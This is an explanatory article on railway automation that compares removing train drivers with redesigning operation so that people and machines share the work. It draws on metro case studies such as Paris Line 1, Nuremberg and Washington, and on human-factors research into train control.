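# Replacing train drivers or redesigning rail operation around people and machines

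## How automatic trains work and where they run

Railway automation moves the work of driving a train and keeping it clear of other trains from people to equipment. Experiments with driverless trains go back to the 1920s, and in 1981 a line in Kobe, Japan, began to carry passengers with no staff on board. Many city railways now run that way. Most long-distance and freight trains still have a driver, and on many lines a computer drives while a person in the cab watches the track. Railways that want more automation can either remove the driver or redistribute the work among equipment, train crews and control rooms.

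### One train, from station to station

On a modern metro line, a dispatcher in a control centre oversees the whole line and decides where trains go, even when they have drivers. Software normally sets the routes from the timetable, and the dispatcher steps in to hold a train, turn one back early or send it around a fault.

The signalling turns that plan into permission to move. Its core is the interlocking, the equipment that locks the points in position and blocks any route that conflicts with another. Older signalling divides the line into fixed sections and allows one train in each. It detects that a train is in a section but not where, so the next train has to wait until the whole section is clear. With communications-based train control (CBTC), which many new metros use, each train calculates its position and reports it by radio. Trackside computers then work out how far the following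 train may go, usually up to the tail of the train in front, less a margin for measurement error. This permission, called the movement authority, lengthens as the train ahead moves off, so trains can run closer together.

Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces the permission. The ATP computer on the train takes the distance left to the end of the movement authority and calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and b the braking rate that the railway can count on, the stopping distance is

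d = vt + v²/2b

For example, a metro train travelling at 80 km/h needs about 290 metres to stop, assuming a two-second delay before braking and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. If the train is going too fast for the remaining distance, automatic train protection (ATP) applies the brakes, whether a person or a computer is driving.

Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within that limit. After the driver closes the doors and gives the start command, ATO accelerates the train, lets it coast and brakes for the next station. During the approach, beacons on the track give the on-board computer exact positions, and the computer recalculates its braking several times so that the train stops at the right point. The equipment then checks that the brakes are on and which side the platform is on before releasing the doors.

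A fault in ATO usually makes a train late or causes it to miss its stopping point, but a fault in ATP can cause a collision, so engineers have to prove ATP to a much stricter standard. They often use ATP to control the release of the doors as well. In March 2019, two trains without passengers collided in Hong Kong during a test of new signalling. The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department concluded that a programming error had made the ATP malfunction.

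The driver on this train hardly touches the controls, but still watches the track ahead, which ATP does not do. ATP works from data on trains, routes and speed limits, so it does not detect a person who has climbed down from the platform or a branch lying across the rails. The driver also checks that nobody is caught in the doors, and takes over when equipment fails. Operation after such a failure is called degraded mode, and it can allow far fewer trains than normal. On New York's Canarsie line, CBTC supports 26 trains an hour, and the back-up signals support 12.

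The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the counterpart to CBTC on European main lines. In its radio-based form, ETCS sends movement authorities to the cab and supervises the train's speed against them. Railways can add ATO to it. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), a paper on camera data for driverless trains, attributes the parallel development of the two similar systems to the different regulations and technical standards for main lines and urban railways.

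### What the Grades of Automation measure

The industry classifies these arrangements by Grade of Automation (GoA), from GoA0 to GoA4. Niels Brandenburger, a human-factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, describes the scale in *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, published by the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). The scale groups the tasks of running a train into safe movement, speed control, door operation and dealing with disruption. At each higher grade, equipment takes over more of these tasks from staff.

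| Grade | Safe movement | Speed | Doors | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Train staff | Train staff |
| GoA1 | Driver, with ATP enforcing the limits | Driver | Train staff | Driver |
| GoA2 | Driver watches the track, ATP enforces the limits | ATO | Usually the driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Equipment | ATO | Attendant on the train | Attendant on the train |
| GoA4 | Equipment | ATO | Equipment | Equipment, backed by control-room and mobile staff |

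The journey described above was at GoA2, as on London's Victoria line. The Docklands Light Railway, also in London, runs at GoA3. Nobody sits in a cab, but each train carries an attendant who looks after the doors and can drive in an emergency. Dubai's metro and Vancouver's SkyTrain run at GoA4.

*Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a paper on the security of train control, gives the usual short definition of GoA4, under which even emergency functions are automatic. GoA4 railways still employ plenty of people. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by a company that operates such lines, lists control-room supervision, maintenance engineering, systems integration, cybersecurity, passenger support and station work among the jobs that remain or grow. An operator has an interest in presenting automation as harmless to jobs, but the list is plausible,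 since trains without crews still break down and their passengers still fall ill. Some operators also keep staff on the trains. Every train on Hong Kong's South Island line carries an attendant, though the line can technically run without one.

These people's actions in degraded mode can matter more than anything that happens in normal service. The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur has run without drivers since 1998. In 2021 the main and back-up control computers on one train both failed, and the operator sent a driver to take it to the depot manually. The driver set off in the wrong direction and hit another train, injuring 213 people. ATP did not intervene because the train had disappeared from the control system when its computers failed. Although the line was classed as GoA4, its safety during the manual move depended on one driver and that driver's contact with the control room.

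The grade does not describe that contact. It specifies who performs each task in planned operation, but not how soon a controller learns of a fault, what the controller can see, how many trains one person looks after or how long help takes to arrive. It also does not indicate whether a GoA2 driver with little to do stays alert. Two railways with the same grade can differ widely in all of this. Brandenburger objects that the scale, like most general classifications of automation, is based on a one-way progression in which equipment gradually replaces human involvement. He prefers an older approach, set out by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, of asking which tasks people do better and which machines do better, then dividing the work accordingly. Engineers call this division function allocation.

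Railways have found the five grades too coarse. On Amsterdam's metro, a driver supervises the train along the line, but the train reverses at the terminus with no one in charge on board, an arrangement the industry calls "GoA2+". In Japan, "GoA2.5" means that the person in the cab is an attendant who watches for obstacles and can stop the train but does not otherwise drive it. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter et al., 2025) reports that Tang Tao of Beijing Jiaotong University has proposed grades that better reflect how much responsibility rests on the vehicle. Such grades would still give little information about the people around the vehicle.

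### Why a metro and a main line are different problems

Most driverless metros are built to keep people off the track, so no machine has to watch for them as a driver would. Trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many lines have glass doors along the platform edge that open only when a train has stopped behind them. Tagiew and colleagues note that people in the field call such lines "horizontal lifts". A lift needs no lookout because its shaft is closed, and for the same reason the trains of the Nuremberg U-Bahn need no cameras to detect people on the track.

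A main line has level crossings, is exposed to trespassers, animals, fallen trees and snow, and carries fast and slow trains, often from several companies. Fencing it like a metro would mean rebuilding a national network. Main-line trains also take far longer to stop than metro trains. By the formula above, a train running at 200 km/h with brakes that can be relied on to slow it by 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 2.3 kilometres to stop, well beyond the distance at which a driver would normally make out a person on the track. A driver often cannot prevent such a collision, but can still sound the horn, brake to reduce the force of the impact, notice that something has been hit and warn other trains. A railway that removes the driver has to decide which of these tasks it must replace.

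Main lines are more orderly than roads. Hunter and colleagues want automation designed and assessed route by route, because the layout of a given route stays fixed, apart from weather, light and the occasional obstacle, and drivers already learn each route before they may drive it. Automation also depends heavily on the setting. Ore railways run in the open too, but they can cross very thinly populated country, they carry no passengers, and one company may own the track, the trains and the mine.

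The two settings also tend to need different kinds of software. Interlockings, ATP and ATO follow rules written by engineers and use a few measured quantities, such as position and speed, so an assessor can check how the system responds in each state it may enter. Engineers cannot write rules of that sort for recognising a person beside the track in a camera image, so developers use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many labelled examples. Its output is an estimate that can be wrong in ways nobody programmed. Tagiew and colleagues expect machine-learned person detection on open lines from GoA3 upwards, because at that level there is no longer a driver in the cab watching the track.

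Hunter and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Peleska and others, write that the European railway safety standards offer no concrete route to approval for machine-learned parts in autonomous train control. The good record of driverless metros is weak evidence about driverless main-line trains, because the metros never had to perceive their surroundings. Calling both "autonomous" tends to obscure this difference. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term for systems that make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. By that definition, most GoA4 metros are hardly autonomous, though highly automatic, because fixed rules govern the trains and a control room supervises them.

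### How far each grade has spread

Metros account for almost all driverless passenger railways. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), is the most complete world count. It records 2,279 km of GoA4 line at the end of 2023, up 75% since 2020. GoA4 lines made up 11% of the world's metro length and 14% of its lines, and two thirds of their length was in the Asia-Pacific region. Sixty urban areas had at least one, up from 13 in 2000. These figures exclude the many GoA2 metros, on which ATO drives and a driver supervises.

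The count is already out of date, mainly because of China. The China Association of Metros (CAMET)'s *2025 年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026) lists 1,828 km operating at GoA4 in mainland China at the end of 2025. CAMET's *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026) gives 1,925 km six months later, plus 149 km on lines that CAMET classes as fully automatic but that ran at a lower grade. The two groups together made up 71 lines in 25 cities and 15.6% of the mainland's urban rail length. Of the 118 km of new metro that opened in the first half of 2026, 90 km was fully automatic, all of it at GoA4. RATP Dev describes driverless operation as increasingly the baseline choice for new metros, and the figures are evidence of this at least in China.

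Some other published totals are plainly too low. RATP Dev puts the world network at a little over 2,300 km, with 1,000 km in China, barely more than half of the 1,925 km that CAMET counted there at the end of 2025. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* quotes a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found 1,686 km in 2023. That is close to UITP's own total for 2021, so the study may rest on older data. Combining UITP's and CAMET's counts gives a more current estimate. UITP attributes about a third of the 2023 length to China, which leaves some 1,550 km elsewhere. Adding CAMET's figure for China brings the total to nearly 3,500 km, not counting anything that has opened outside China since 2023, such as the six lines in Riyadh. The total is approximate because the two associations define a metro slightly differently, but the world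 has probably already passed the 3,400 km that the Roland Berger study expected by 2030.

Automation is at a much earlier stage on main lines, where most trains run at GoA1 or below. A few busy sections use GoA2, including the Thameslink route through central London, where ATO works over ETCS. Driverless running is rare. Kyushu Railway Company in Japan runs its Kashii line at GoA2.5, with an attendant in the cab instead of a driver. In the Czech Republic, a driverless passenger train has run since 2025 on a short line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov, on weekends in the tourist season. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) describes highly automated main-line running in Germany as a future goal, and lists as an open problem how a driverless train would detect that it has run something over. In June 2026, Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership,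 presented results from trials in Sweden and Norway of remote driving as a fallback for GoA3 and GoA4 trains. The trials used a demonstrator, and the fallback is not yet in regular service.

The main exception to this slow progress is a freight railway. In October 2017 the mining company Rio Tinto tested a fully autonomous train over 100 km of its iron ore railway in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. By the end of 2018 its AutoHaul system was operating at GoA4, with accreditation from the national rail safety regulator. AutoHaul shows that a heavy train can run long distances on open track with nobody on board. It is much less certain that this would work on a railway with passengers, dense traffic and many neighbours.

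### Two ways to go on from here

Railways that want to automate further can take one of two design approaches. In the first, substitution, the railway gives each of the driver's tasks to a machine or eliminates it, until the train needs no driver. Closed metros are the model for this approach, and some in the industry expect all metro lines to become fully automated. Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP told RATP Dev that this is "only a matter of time".

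Under collaborative design, the railway first decides how people and machines will share the work, then builds the equipment, jobs and rules around that division. This does not require anyone in the cab. In Brandenburger's version, the train runs at GoA3 or GoA4 and alerts a remote train operator when it meets a situation beyond its limits. The operator works away from the train and can supervise it, drive it or direct its recovery. Sensing and decision-making may also be spread across the train, the trackside, the control room and the staff, which is known as distributed intelligence.

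Replacing drivers and redesigning the operation around people and machines can both leave the cab empty, but they differ on what must be in place before the driver leaves. Much depends on how much of a driver's work is driving and how much is noticing, judging and talking to people. If a person who only watches an automatic train can still react in time, a railway can reasonably stop at GoA2; if not, GoA2 may be the worst of the grades. Remote staff may be able to take over in difficult cases, or they may lack the view, the radio link or the time. Someone must also be accountable for an accident when no one was driving. The gains in capacity and cost may come from removing the driver, or mostly from better signalling that a railway could have with the driver still on board.

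## The case for removing the driver

The case for driverless trains starts with the fact that rails steer the train, so a computer only has to control its speed and stop it when necessary. Baruch Feigenbaum, who leads transport policy at the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, argues that a road vehicle should be much harder to automate because it faces all sorts of obstacles. Yet McMurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, reports that robotaxis are spreading in the United States while almost every transit system there keeps an operator on board. Feigenbaum explains this by saying that transit is "where innovation goes to die".

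Automatic train protection (ATP) already guards against the worst driving errors, and automatic train operation (ATO) can do the rest of the driving. That leaves the driver as a back-up to equipment that the railway has to make safe anyway.

ATP depends on good maintenance. In 2009 a collision near Fort Totten station in Washington killed nine people, and federal investigators blamed a maintenance problem in the signalling that keeps trains apart. Randy Clarke, who runs the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), told McMurray that the fault had nothing to do with ATO, which WMATA switched off after the crash and restored only in 2024 and 2025. Washington's trains have always had operators on board, so the crash is also weak evidence for keeping drivers.

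Drivers also make familiar mistakes, such as passing red signals, braking late, stopping in the wrong place or opening the doors on the wrong side. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026) describes a minor example. An operator coming downhill towards a red signal in a rail yard increased the braking too late, passed the signal at about 8 km/h and stopped just over a metre beyond it. The train was in a mode that allows movement in the yard without speed commands, so it was up to the operator to stop in time. Engineers can write rules against such errors because they can anticipate them. The Red Line project presented to WMATA's board in *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026) would install CBTC in three yards as well as along the line.

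Automatic driving introduces its own errors. WTOP's *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (2025) reported about 220 station overruns on the Red Line in the few months after ATO returned, and the city's rail safety regulator advised WMATA to postpone its plans for automatic operation. An overrun is mostly a nuisance with an operator on board, but an unattended train has to detect the error, keep its doors shut and correct its position, or wait for someone in the control room to deal with it.

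Supporters of removal are most critical of the half-automated job. *Automated Metros* (Klemenz and Norrenbrock, 2014), written by two consultants at a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary, lists the duties that remain for staff at GoA2, from watching the track to handling emergencies. These are serious responsibilities, but on most journeys they give the driver very little to do. If attention fades under those conditions, which evidence would have to show, the railway is paying for a safeguard that may be absent when needed, and the driver is still held responsible for the result.

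Vance Tsuda, project director of Honolulu's driverless Skyline, goes further and says that hybrid systems are less safe than full automation. Tsuda gives the example of a person who overlooks an open door and clears the train to leave. Honolulu has had no crash or injury associated with automation, but its line has been open for only three years and was designed for driverless running. The record is consistent with Tsuda's claim but is weak evidence for it, because it includes no comparison with a hybrid line.

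If the half-automated job is the weak point, a railway should keep it for as short a time as possible. RATP Dev recommends switching many existing lines directly to full automation, because intermediate systems may later need substantial redesign. Not everyone in its study agrees. Eric Peissel of WSP, who expects every metro to become fully automated eventually, calls GoA3 "an interesting step" for an old line because it avoids the high cost of platform doors.

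### How an unattended metro does without a driver

Engineers designing a GoA4 metro can automate a driver's task, eliminate it by removing the hazard behind it, or assign it to other people.

| Driver's task | Arrangement on an unattended metro | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of other trains and within the speed limit | ATP and ATO | Automated |
| Watch for people on the track | Platform doors, tunnels and fences | Designed out |
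| Watch for people where a station has no platform doors | Sensors that stop trains when something enters the track | Automated |
| Check that nobody is caught in the doors | Door sensors, plus detectors where the gap to the platform doors is wide | Automated |
| Deal with a fault | Reset command from the control room, or a technician who goes to the train | Moved to controllers and mobile staff |
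| Answer a passenger alarm | Live camera picture and intercom, while the train runs on to the next station | Movement automated, contact moved to controllers |
| Respond to a fire | Detection equipment, a run to the next station, then staff and firefighters | Partly automated, partly moved |
| Lead an evacuation | Announcements from the control room until staff arrive | Moved to controllers, mobile staff and the passengers themselves |
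| Make the train safe when control equipment fails | ATP brakes the train to a standstill | Automated |

Platform doors do the most to make removing the driver possible. WMATA plans doors about 1.7 metres high for the Red Line. Doors of that height suit old stations because they have little effect on ventilation, unlike full-height screens. To support the case for doors, WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) cites six deaths on its network in 2024, eight in 2025 and ten in 2026 by July, as well as 123 trespassing incidents in each of 2024 and 2025. Every train had an operator in the cab throughout this period. In its *Rail Modernization Program Plan* (2025), WMATA expects platform doors to reduce deaths and trespassing by 80% to 100%.

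This is a strong case for platform doors but a weaker one for removing drivers. WMATA's plan attributes 95% of the programme's safety benefits to full automation and only 5% to the new signalling, but it counts the doors as part of automation. A railway can install platform doors and keep its drivers, as London did on the Jubilee line, and WMATA describes the doors as having "stand-alone benefits". Clarke's public defence of the project has the same gap. Washingtonian quotes Clarke telling the board that the modernisation "is not about getting rid of employees" and presenting it as a way to stop trains from hitting people. The doors do help the case for replacing drivers by removing one of the main reasons to have them, which is to watch the platform edge.

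Copenhagen's metro opened in 2002 as a GoA4 system with platform doors at the underground stations and obstacle sensors at the outdoor ones. According to WMATA, the sensors raised so many false alarms that trains kept stopping unnecessarily, and in 2014 and 2015 the operator replaced them with doors. The engineers had to make the sensors sensitive because a missed person could die, while a false alarm only delays a train. Keeping people off the track with doors worked better than detecting them with sensors, even on a line with controlled access and known station layouts.

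Platform doors also create a new hazard on curved platforms, where a passenger can end up between the closed train doors and the closed platform doors. On a conventional line, the driver would watch for this. On Line 1 of the Paris metro, the operator "had to invent" a solution, the line's managing director, Guillaume Bougeard, told ITS International. Engineers fitted an emergency release bar on the track side of the platform doors wherever the gap exceeded a set limit, and added laser detectors at the ends of the platforms at Bastille, where the gaps are largest. To stop people falling through, they installed a step with rubber teeth 20 centimetres below the platform edge, soft enough for a train to brush against without damage.

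Driverless trains also need a way to handle ordinary door faults. On Nuremberg's driverless U3 line, which opened in June 2008, the software sometimes failed to detect that a poorly adjusted door had closed. *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around* (Müller, 2009) reports 99% availability over the first months, which included 575,800 station stops. Müller, then managing director of the city's transport company, adds that every train still carried a member of staff, who could usually fix a door before passengers noticed. The 99% figure therefore describes automatic trains with staff on board, and is weaker evidence of how they would have performed without staff.

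Controllers can clear some faults remotely by resetting equipment on the train, but other faults require someone to go there. Paris set up mobile teams every four or five stations along Line 1 to recover or assist trains in difficulty, which Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* describes as a short-term measure. The need for such help makes the reliability of the train itself more important. When transit officials from Honolulu, Copenhagen, London and Madrid reviewed WMATA's plans in 2026, they supported the aim of GoA4 but told WMATA to check whether supporting systems, including the rail cars, were reliable enough for it. Their support is useful evidence that the engineering is feasible, but less useful for deciding whether Washington should do it, because WMATA chose the reviewers for their experience with similar projects, and one of them was Tsuda.

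Klemenz and Norrenbrock argue that disruption is in some ways easier to manage without drivers. Controllers can bring a spare train into service without finding someone to drive it, change the timetable without calling each driver, and reverse a train without waiting for the driver to walk to the other end. These advantages depend on the trains responding to commands, and a railway with someone on board is better placed to deal with a train that doesn't.

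### Converting a working line: Paris Line 1

RATP, the Paris transport operator, had run Line 14 without drivers since opening it in 1998. Line 1 was much harder to automate because it dated from 1900 and carried about 750,000 passengers a day, more than any other line on the network. *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012) gives the project manager's account of why RATP chose it. All the equipment that automation would replace was due for renewal, except for trains bought in 1997, which RATP could move to Line 4. Delays were also a problem, and 72% of them came from intrusions into the tracks and tunnels and from passengers blocking train doors.

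RATP began a feasibility study in January 2003. Its board approved the project in April 2004, and the regional transport authority did so that December. Before ordering platform doors, RATP tried three types at two stations on Line 13 in 2006, because no manufacturer had a suitable product ready. The available Japanese doors were at most 1.2 metres high, and RATP wanted 1.5. Line 1's old platforms needed strengthening to carry the load. Crews installed the first doors on a disused platform at Porte Maillot in November 2008 and finished at Bastille, which has tight curves at both ends, in April 2011.

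During those years the trains still had drivers. Engineers added antennas to the old trains so that they could open the platform doors, and drivers had to line the trains up with the doors when they stopped. Rail Engineer puts the error rate at one stop in 10,000. Siemens installed a new control system on top of the old signalling so that a new control centre could manage both kinds of train. The new trains, built by Alstom, had no cabs and carried separate radio systems for train control, video and voice. Software also replaced the relays in the interlocking.

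The first eight driverless trains entered passenger service on 3 November 2011 and shared the line with trains that still had drivers. RATP replaced the remaining trains with drivers as new ones arrived, and completed the conversion in 2012. During the changeover, automatic trains could move at the termini with nobody on board, so RATP marked out where staff could walk and which areas were off limits. About 250 drivers had worked on the line. Under agreements with the unions, some transferred to other lines, some stayed until retirement and others retrained for jobs in stations or the control centre.

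RATP has described this as the first conversion of an existing line without interrupting traffic, which is only roughly true. Churchill mentions one weekend closure per station while concrete dried, as well as late-evening and Sunday-morning closures for tests, and says 0.7% of passengers were affected. CLEARSY's *Opening and closing Screen Doors Line 1 Paris* (2020) describes periods of disruption lasting up to several months, when buses replaced trains on some sections at certain times. The two accounts are compatible if the months refer to repeated Sunday closures. Either way, the line ran on most days during about four years of construction.

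The reported results are good. On 9 January 2012, when a fault closed part of the busy RER A railway, RATP put every available train on Line 1 and carried a million people. In its case study of the Paris metro, WMATA reports a rise in punctuality from 79% to 98%, without saying on which line, and trains as close as 85 seconds apart. RATP finished converting Line 4 in December 2023, and trespassing incidents there fell to zero the following year, which RATP Dev attributes to the platform doors.

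It is hard to say how much of this came from removing drivers, because Line 1 received new trains, new signalling and platform doors in the same programme. Intrusions and blocked doors had caused nearly three-quarters of its delays, so the platform doors alone could have produced much of the improvement in reliability with drivers still on board. The million-passenger day is better evidence for replacing drivers, because better signalling alone does not let an operator add trains without calling in drivers. On that day, though, the line was still running a mixture of driverless and conventional trains.

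Nuremberg is a partial check on the Paris example. Its U2 line shared 3.5 km of track with the driverless U3, and Railway Gazette reports that U2 carried its first passengers without drivers on 28 September 2009, with full conversion due by 2 January 2010. The changeover was quick because the city had planned for it when building the U3, and trains with and without drivers had already shared the track for more than a year. Müller found mixed running much harder to handle than running only one type of train, which fits the view that a railway should not stay partly converted for long.

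Neither case means that conversion is always worthwhile. UITP's *Brownfield metro automations* describes full automation of an existing line as "far from being as obvious a choice" as it is for a new one. UITP advises converting a line when its existing equipment is near the end of its life, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. Line 1 met that condition unusually well. Despite its experience with Line 1, RATP found Line 4 harder to convert, as its chief executive, Jean Castex, acknowledged when the work ended.

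### When stopping is not safe

Railway engineers treat a standstill as the safe state. If an unattended train loses its position or its radio link, automatic train protection (ATP) applies the brakes and holds other trains back. This protects very well against collisions, but whether the people inside are safe depends on where the train has stopped and why.

A fire in a tunnel is the clearest exception. A train that stops between stations keeps its passengers close to the smoke and far from the exits, so it should usually continue to the next station. Line 1 applies this principle to passenger alarms in general. The train continues to the next station unless it has already stopped, and the control room receives a picture from the carriage. For Nuremberg, PB Consult drew up a separate fire-protection concept for preventing, detecting, monitoring and fighting fires, covering both unattended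 trains and mixed running (*Unattended Automated Metro Nuremberg*).

During a fire, a train can continue to the next station only if it can still move. The fire may damage the power supply or the control cables, or an unrelated fault may make ATP apply the brakes. The two safety principles then conflict, since ATP requires the train to stand still while the fire makes it urgent to leave. A driver could take the controls and, with the control room's permission, drive forward slowly on sight. Someone has to reach an unattended train first, unless it was designed to let controllers move it remotely.

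Most stranded trains are not on fire, but they can still become dangerous. STRMTG's *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), a presentation by France's safety service for guided transport, reports an average of 40 evacuations between stations each year over the previous decade, with a rising trend. According to the presentation, automatic control systems frequently fall back to a safe stop that leaves trains in tunnels. Once a train has stopped outside the station area, a passenger who pulls the evacuation handle starts an evacuation that the operator cannot reverse. People on the track can force the operator to halt other trains, whose passengers may then get out too. Some of the largest evacuations between 2016 and 2023 involved several thousand people.

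These figures do not show that driverless trains are worse. The large evacuations include some on the RER A, where trains have drivers, and the annual average does not compare staffed and unstaffed lines. STRMTG is more concerned about the future, when it expects more driverless lines, longer distances between stations and trains carrying up to 2,000 people, all of which make it harder for a small number of staff to reach and guide everyone.

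John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union in the United States, puts the objection most sharply. He told McMurray that if passengers have to evacuate themselves, the result is "a disaster in a system which runs on a third rail", the live rail that powers the train. Operators accept that such evacuations happen, and UITP has published a collection of its members' experience with "spontaneous evacuations", in which passengers leave a train with no staff to help them.

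Klemenz and Norrenbrock, two consultants who generally favour unattended operation, point out that the driver may be unable to help in a severe accident, and passengers on a conventional train then have to rely on the control room, just as they would on a driverless one. That is true of the worst crashes, but a driver would be unhurt in most of the events that strand a train. The consultants concede that staff on board "could significantly increase passenger safety", although they conclude that staff would not make the system itself safer.

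The more practical reply is to reduce the number of stranded trains and reach the remaining ones quickly. Of the 19 good-practice sheets that STRMTG prepared for operators, 12 deal with prevention, including more robust control systems and better procedures. Clarke says that Washington will still need workers to respond to emergencies. RATP Dev accepts that with nobody on board "incidents can escalate faster if passengers feel unattended", and calls for rapid detection, field teams ready to move and communications that still work after a failure. This reply is more convincing for some lines than others. In Paris, where stations are close together and teams wait every few stops, help may be only a short walk away. The same procedure is much less useful on a line with long tunnels and few staff at night.

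STRMTG's advice to passengers shows how much driverless operation depends on their cooperation. STRMTG advises them to leave the handle alone, be patient and reassure others, even if the train is very hot, and to press the call button if there is real danger. Without a driver to make these requests in person, a controller has to make them over a loudspeaker, possibly to several trains at once.

### From closed lines to open ones

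Feigenbaum's point about fixed rails also applies to a main line, since the train still cannot steer. But a main line cannot keep people off the track as a metro does, so it has to detect obstacles automatically instead, an approach Copenhagen gave up at a few outdoor stations.

Suppliers reply that better sensors will solve this. *Robots on rails*, an article by the French technology company Thales, predicts trains that can "see" and "think", detect obstacles invisible to a human driver and read lineside signals. If a train could read signals, a railway would not need to replace its signalling before automating. Copenhagen's sensors came from an earlier generation, so their failure does not rule out Thales' prediction. However, the article presents the prediction largely as a belief about where the technology is heading and gives no performance measurements to support it.

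Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes trials of a system for driverless movements in a shunting yard. In good daylight, with the train standing still, the equipment consistently detected people at about 50 to 70 metres, and trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. Most of the objects the machine-learned detector missed were far away or in crowded scenes. Its false alarms were mostly on the cautious side, such as flagging people who were standing safely behind the line on a platform.

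Those distances are useful in a yard but far too short for main-line speeds. With a two-second delay and a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train can stop within 50 to 70 metres from roughly 25 to 31 km/h. Supporters can fairly answer that a driver often could not stop in time either, and that a machine should only have to match the driver. That lowers the standard for detecting obstacles, but someone or something must still do the driver's work after a collision.

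In its article, Thales expects less equipment beside the track as trains become able to locate themselves, but even Thales warns against letting the track become entirely "dumb". It sees a case for keeping communication between track, train and control centre, with fibre-optic sensors along the line that detect trains and measure their speed, weight and wheel condition.

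## The case for designing around people and machines together

Supporters of collaborative design start from the situations that are hardest to automate. In his paper for ERA, Niels Brandenburger expects suppliers to build equipment that drives better than people in routine conditions, as long as ETCS fully protects the train. He counts that as roughly the first 70 to 80 percent of automating a main line, though the percentages are only illustrative. The rest covers situations where full protection is unavailable, the train has a poor estimate of its position, the sensors cannot reliably detect objects, or a fault is hard to diagnose. It also includes bad weather and sports fans who push on the platform or force the doors open. His argument depends only on each further step of automation costing more and achieving less, so that at some point it makes more sense to give the remaining work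 to people.

Brandenburger wants to keep people's ability to solve problems, make decisions and talk to others, wherever they work, but he does not want to preserve the driver's present job. He reports early results in which staff working with GoA3 and GoA4 trains had a more balanced workload and less fatigue than GoA2 drivers.

Researchers in France have reached a similar position. Pacaux-Lemoine, Gadmer and Richard (2020), in *Train remote driving*, argue that railways cannot transfer metro automation directly to main lines and freight, where trains are more likely to meet unexpected events. Vanderhaegen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Human factors and automation in future railway systems*, make the broader claim that a railway is more resilient to risks and threats if people contribute to its control and supervision, to different degrees and in different ways. Their article introduces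 a journal issue of field studies, simulations and accident analyses, so it is better read as a research programme than as a test of the claim.

Many engineers assume the opposite. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes helping or replacing the driver as "a direct transfer of human tasks to the machine", which then has to obey signals, detect abnormal behaviour, react to unplanned events and deal with the weather. The two sides disagree about whether the tasks stay the same when they are transferred.

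### From lists of tasks to models of cooperation

Paul Fitts drew up his list in 1951 for a report on air navigation and traffic control. He judged people better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines better at responding quickly, repeating routine actions and calculating. Engineers still call such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". On a railway, ATP can compare a train's speed with the limit many times a second for years, while a person is better at working out why a crowd has started running along a platform.

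Such a list goes out of date as machines improve. Fitts put pattern recognition in the human column, but cameras with machine learning now do much of it. The list also assigns each task entirely to people or to machines, rather than dividing it between them.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a finer division, splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Automation at each stage can vary from fully manual to fully automatic. At GoA2, equipment handles all four stages of speed control. It measures the train's position, calculates the distance left, chooses how hard to brake and applies the brakes. If there is an object on the track, the driver does nearly everything, from noticing it to moving the brake handle.

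This makes a designer's choices easier to see. One camera system might mark a possible person on a screen and leave the decision to the driver, while another might brake at once and ask for a human opinion afterwards. A supplier could advertise both as automatic obstacle detection, even though they give people quite different jobs. Later researchers combined levels and stages into a single "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes over a later one.

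The main objection to all these schemes is that automating one task changes the others. A driver who controls the speed by hand has to look ahead, and feels how the train responds on a wet rail. Once ATO controls the speed, the driver still has to watch the track but has less reason to look and less recent practice at driving. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Automation also creates tasks that weren't part of the driver's original job. Someone has to know which mode the train is in, decide when to take over, and hand control back properly.

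The objection also applies to Brandenburger, who prefers Fitts's approach over the GoA scale. Dividing work by skill is of little use if the division then erodes the skill. He partly avoids the problem because he studies not only whether people or machines do each task better, but also the workload and fatigue that a given division produces.

Models of human-machine cooperation try to address this by separating two abilities. "Know-how" is the ability to do the job alone, which for a train means reading the situation, choosing a speed and controlling it. "Know-how-to-cooperate" is the ability to find out what a partner is doing, notice where their actions conflict with one's own and settle who does what. An ATO system may have excellent know-how and stop within centimetres of the right place, but if it brakes in a tunnel without giving the attendant a reason, it has little know-how-to-cooperate.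 The attendant then cannot tell whether to reassure passengers or prepare to evacuate them.

Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, treats know-how-to-cooperate as something engineers can improve in a machine. He describes three ways to do this: monitoring the operator's mental state, sharing out the work, and maintaining "common ground", an up-to-date understanding shared by both sides. Much of his experimental work concerns settings other than railways, including surveillance tasks and dialogue between fighter pilots, so its value for train operation still needs testing.

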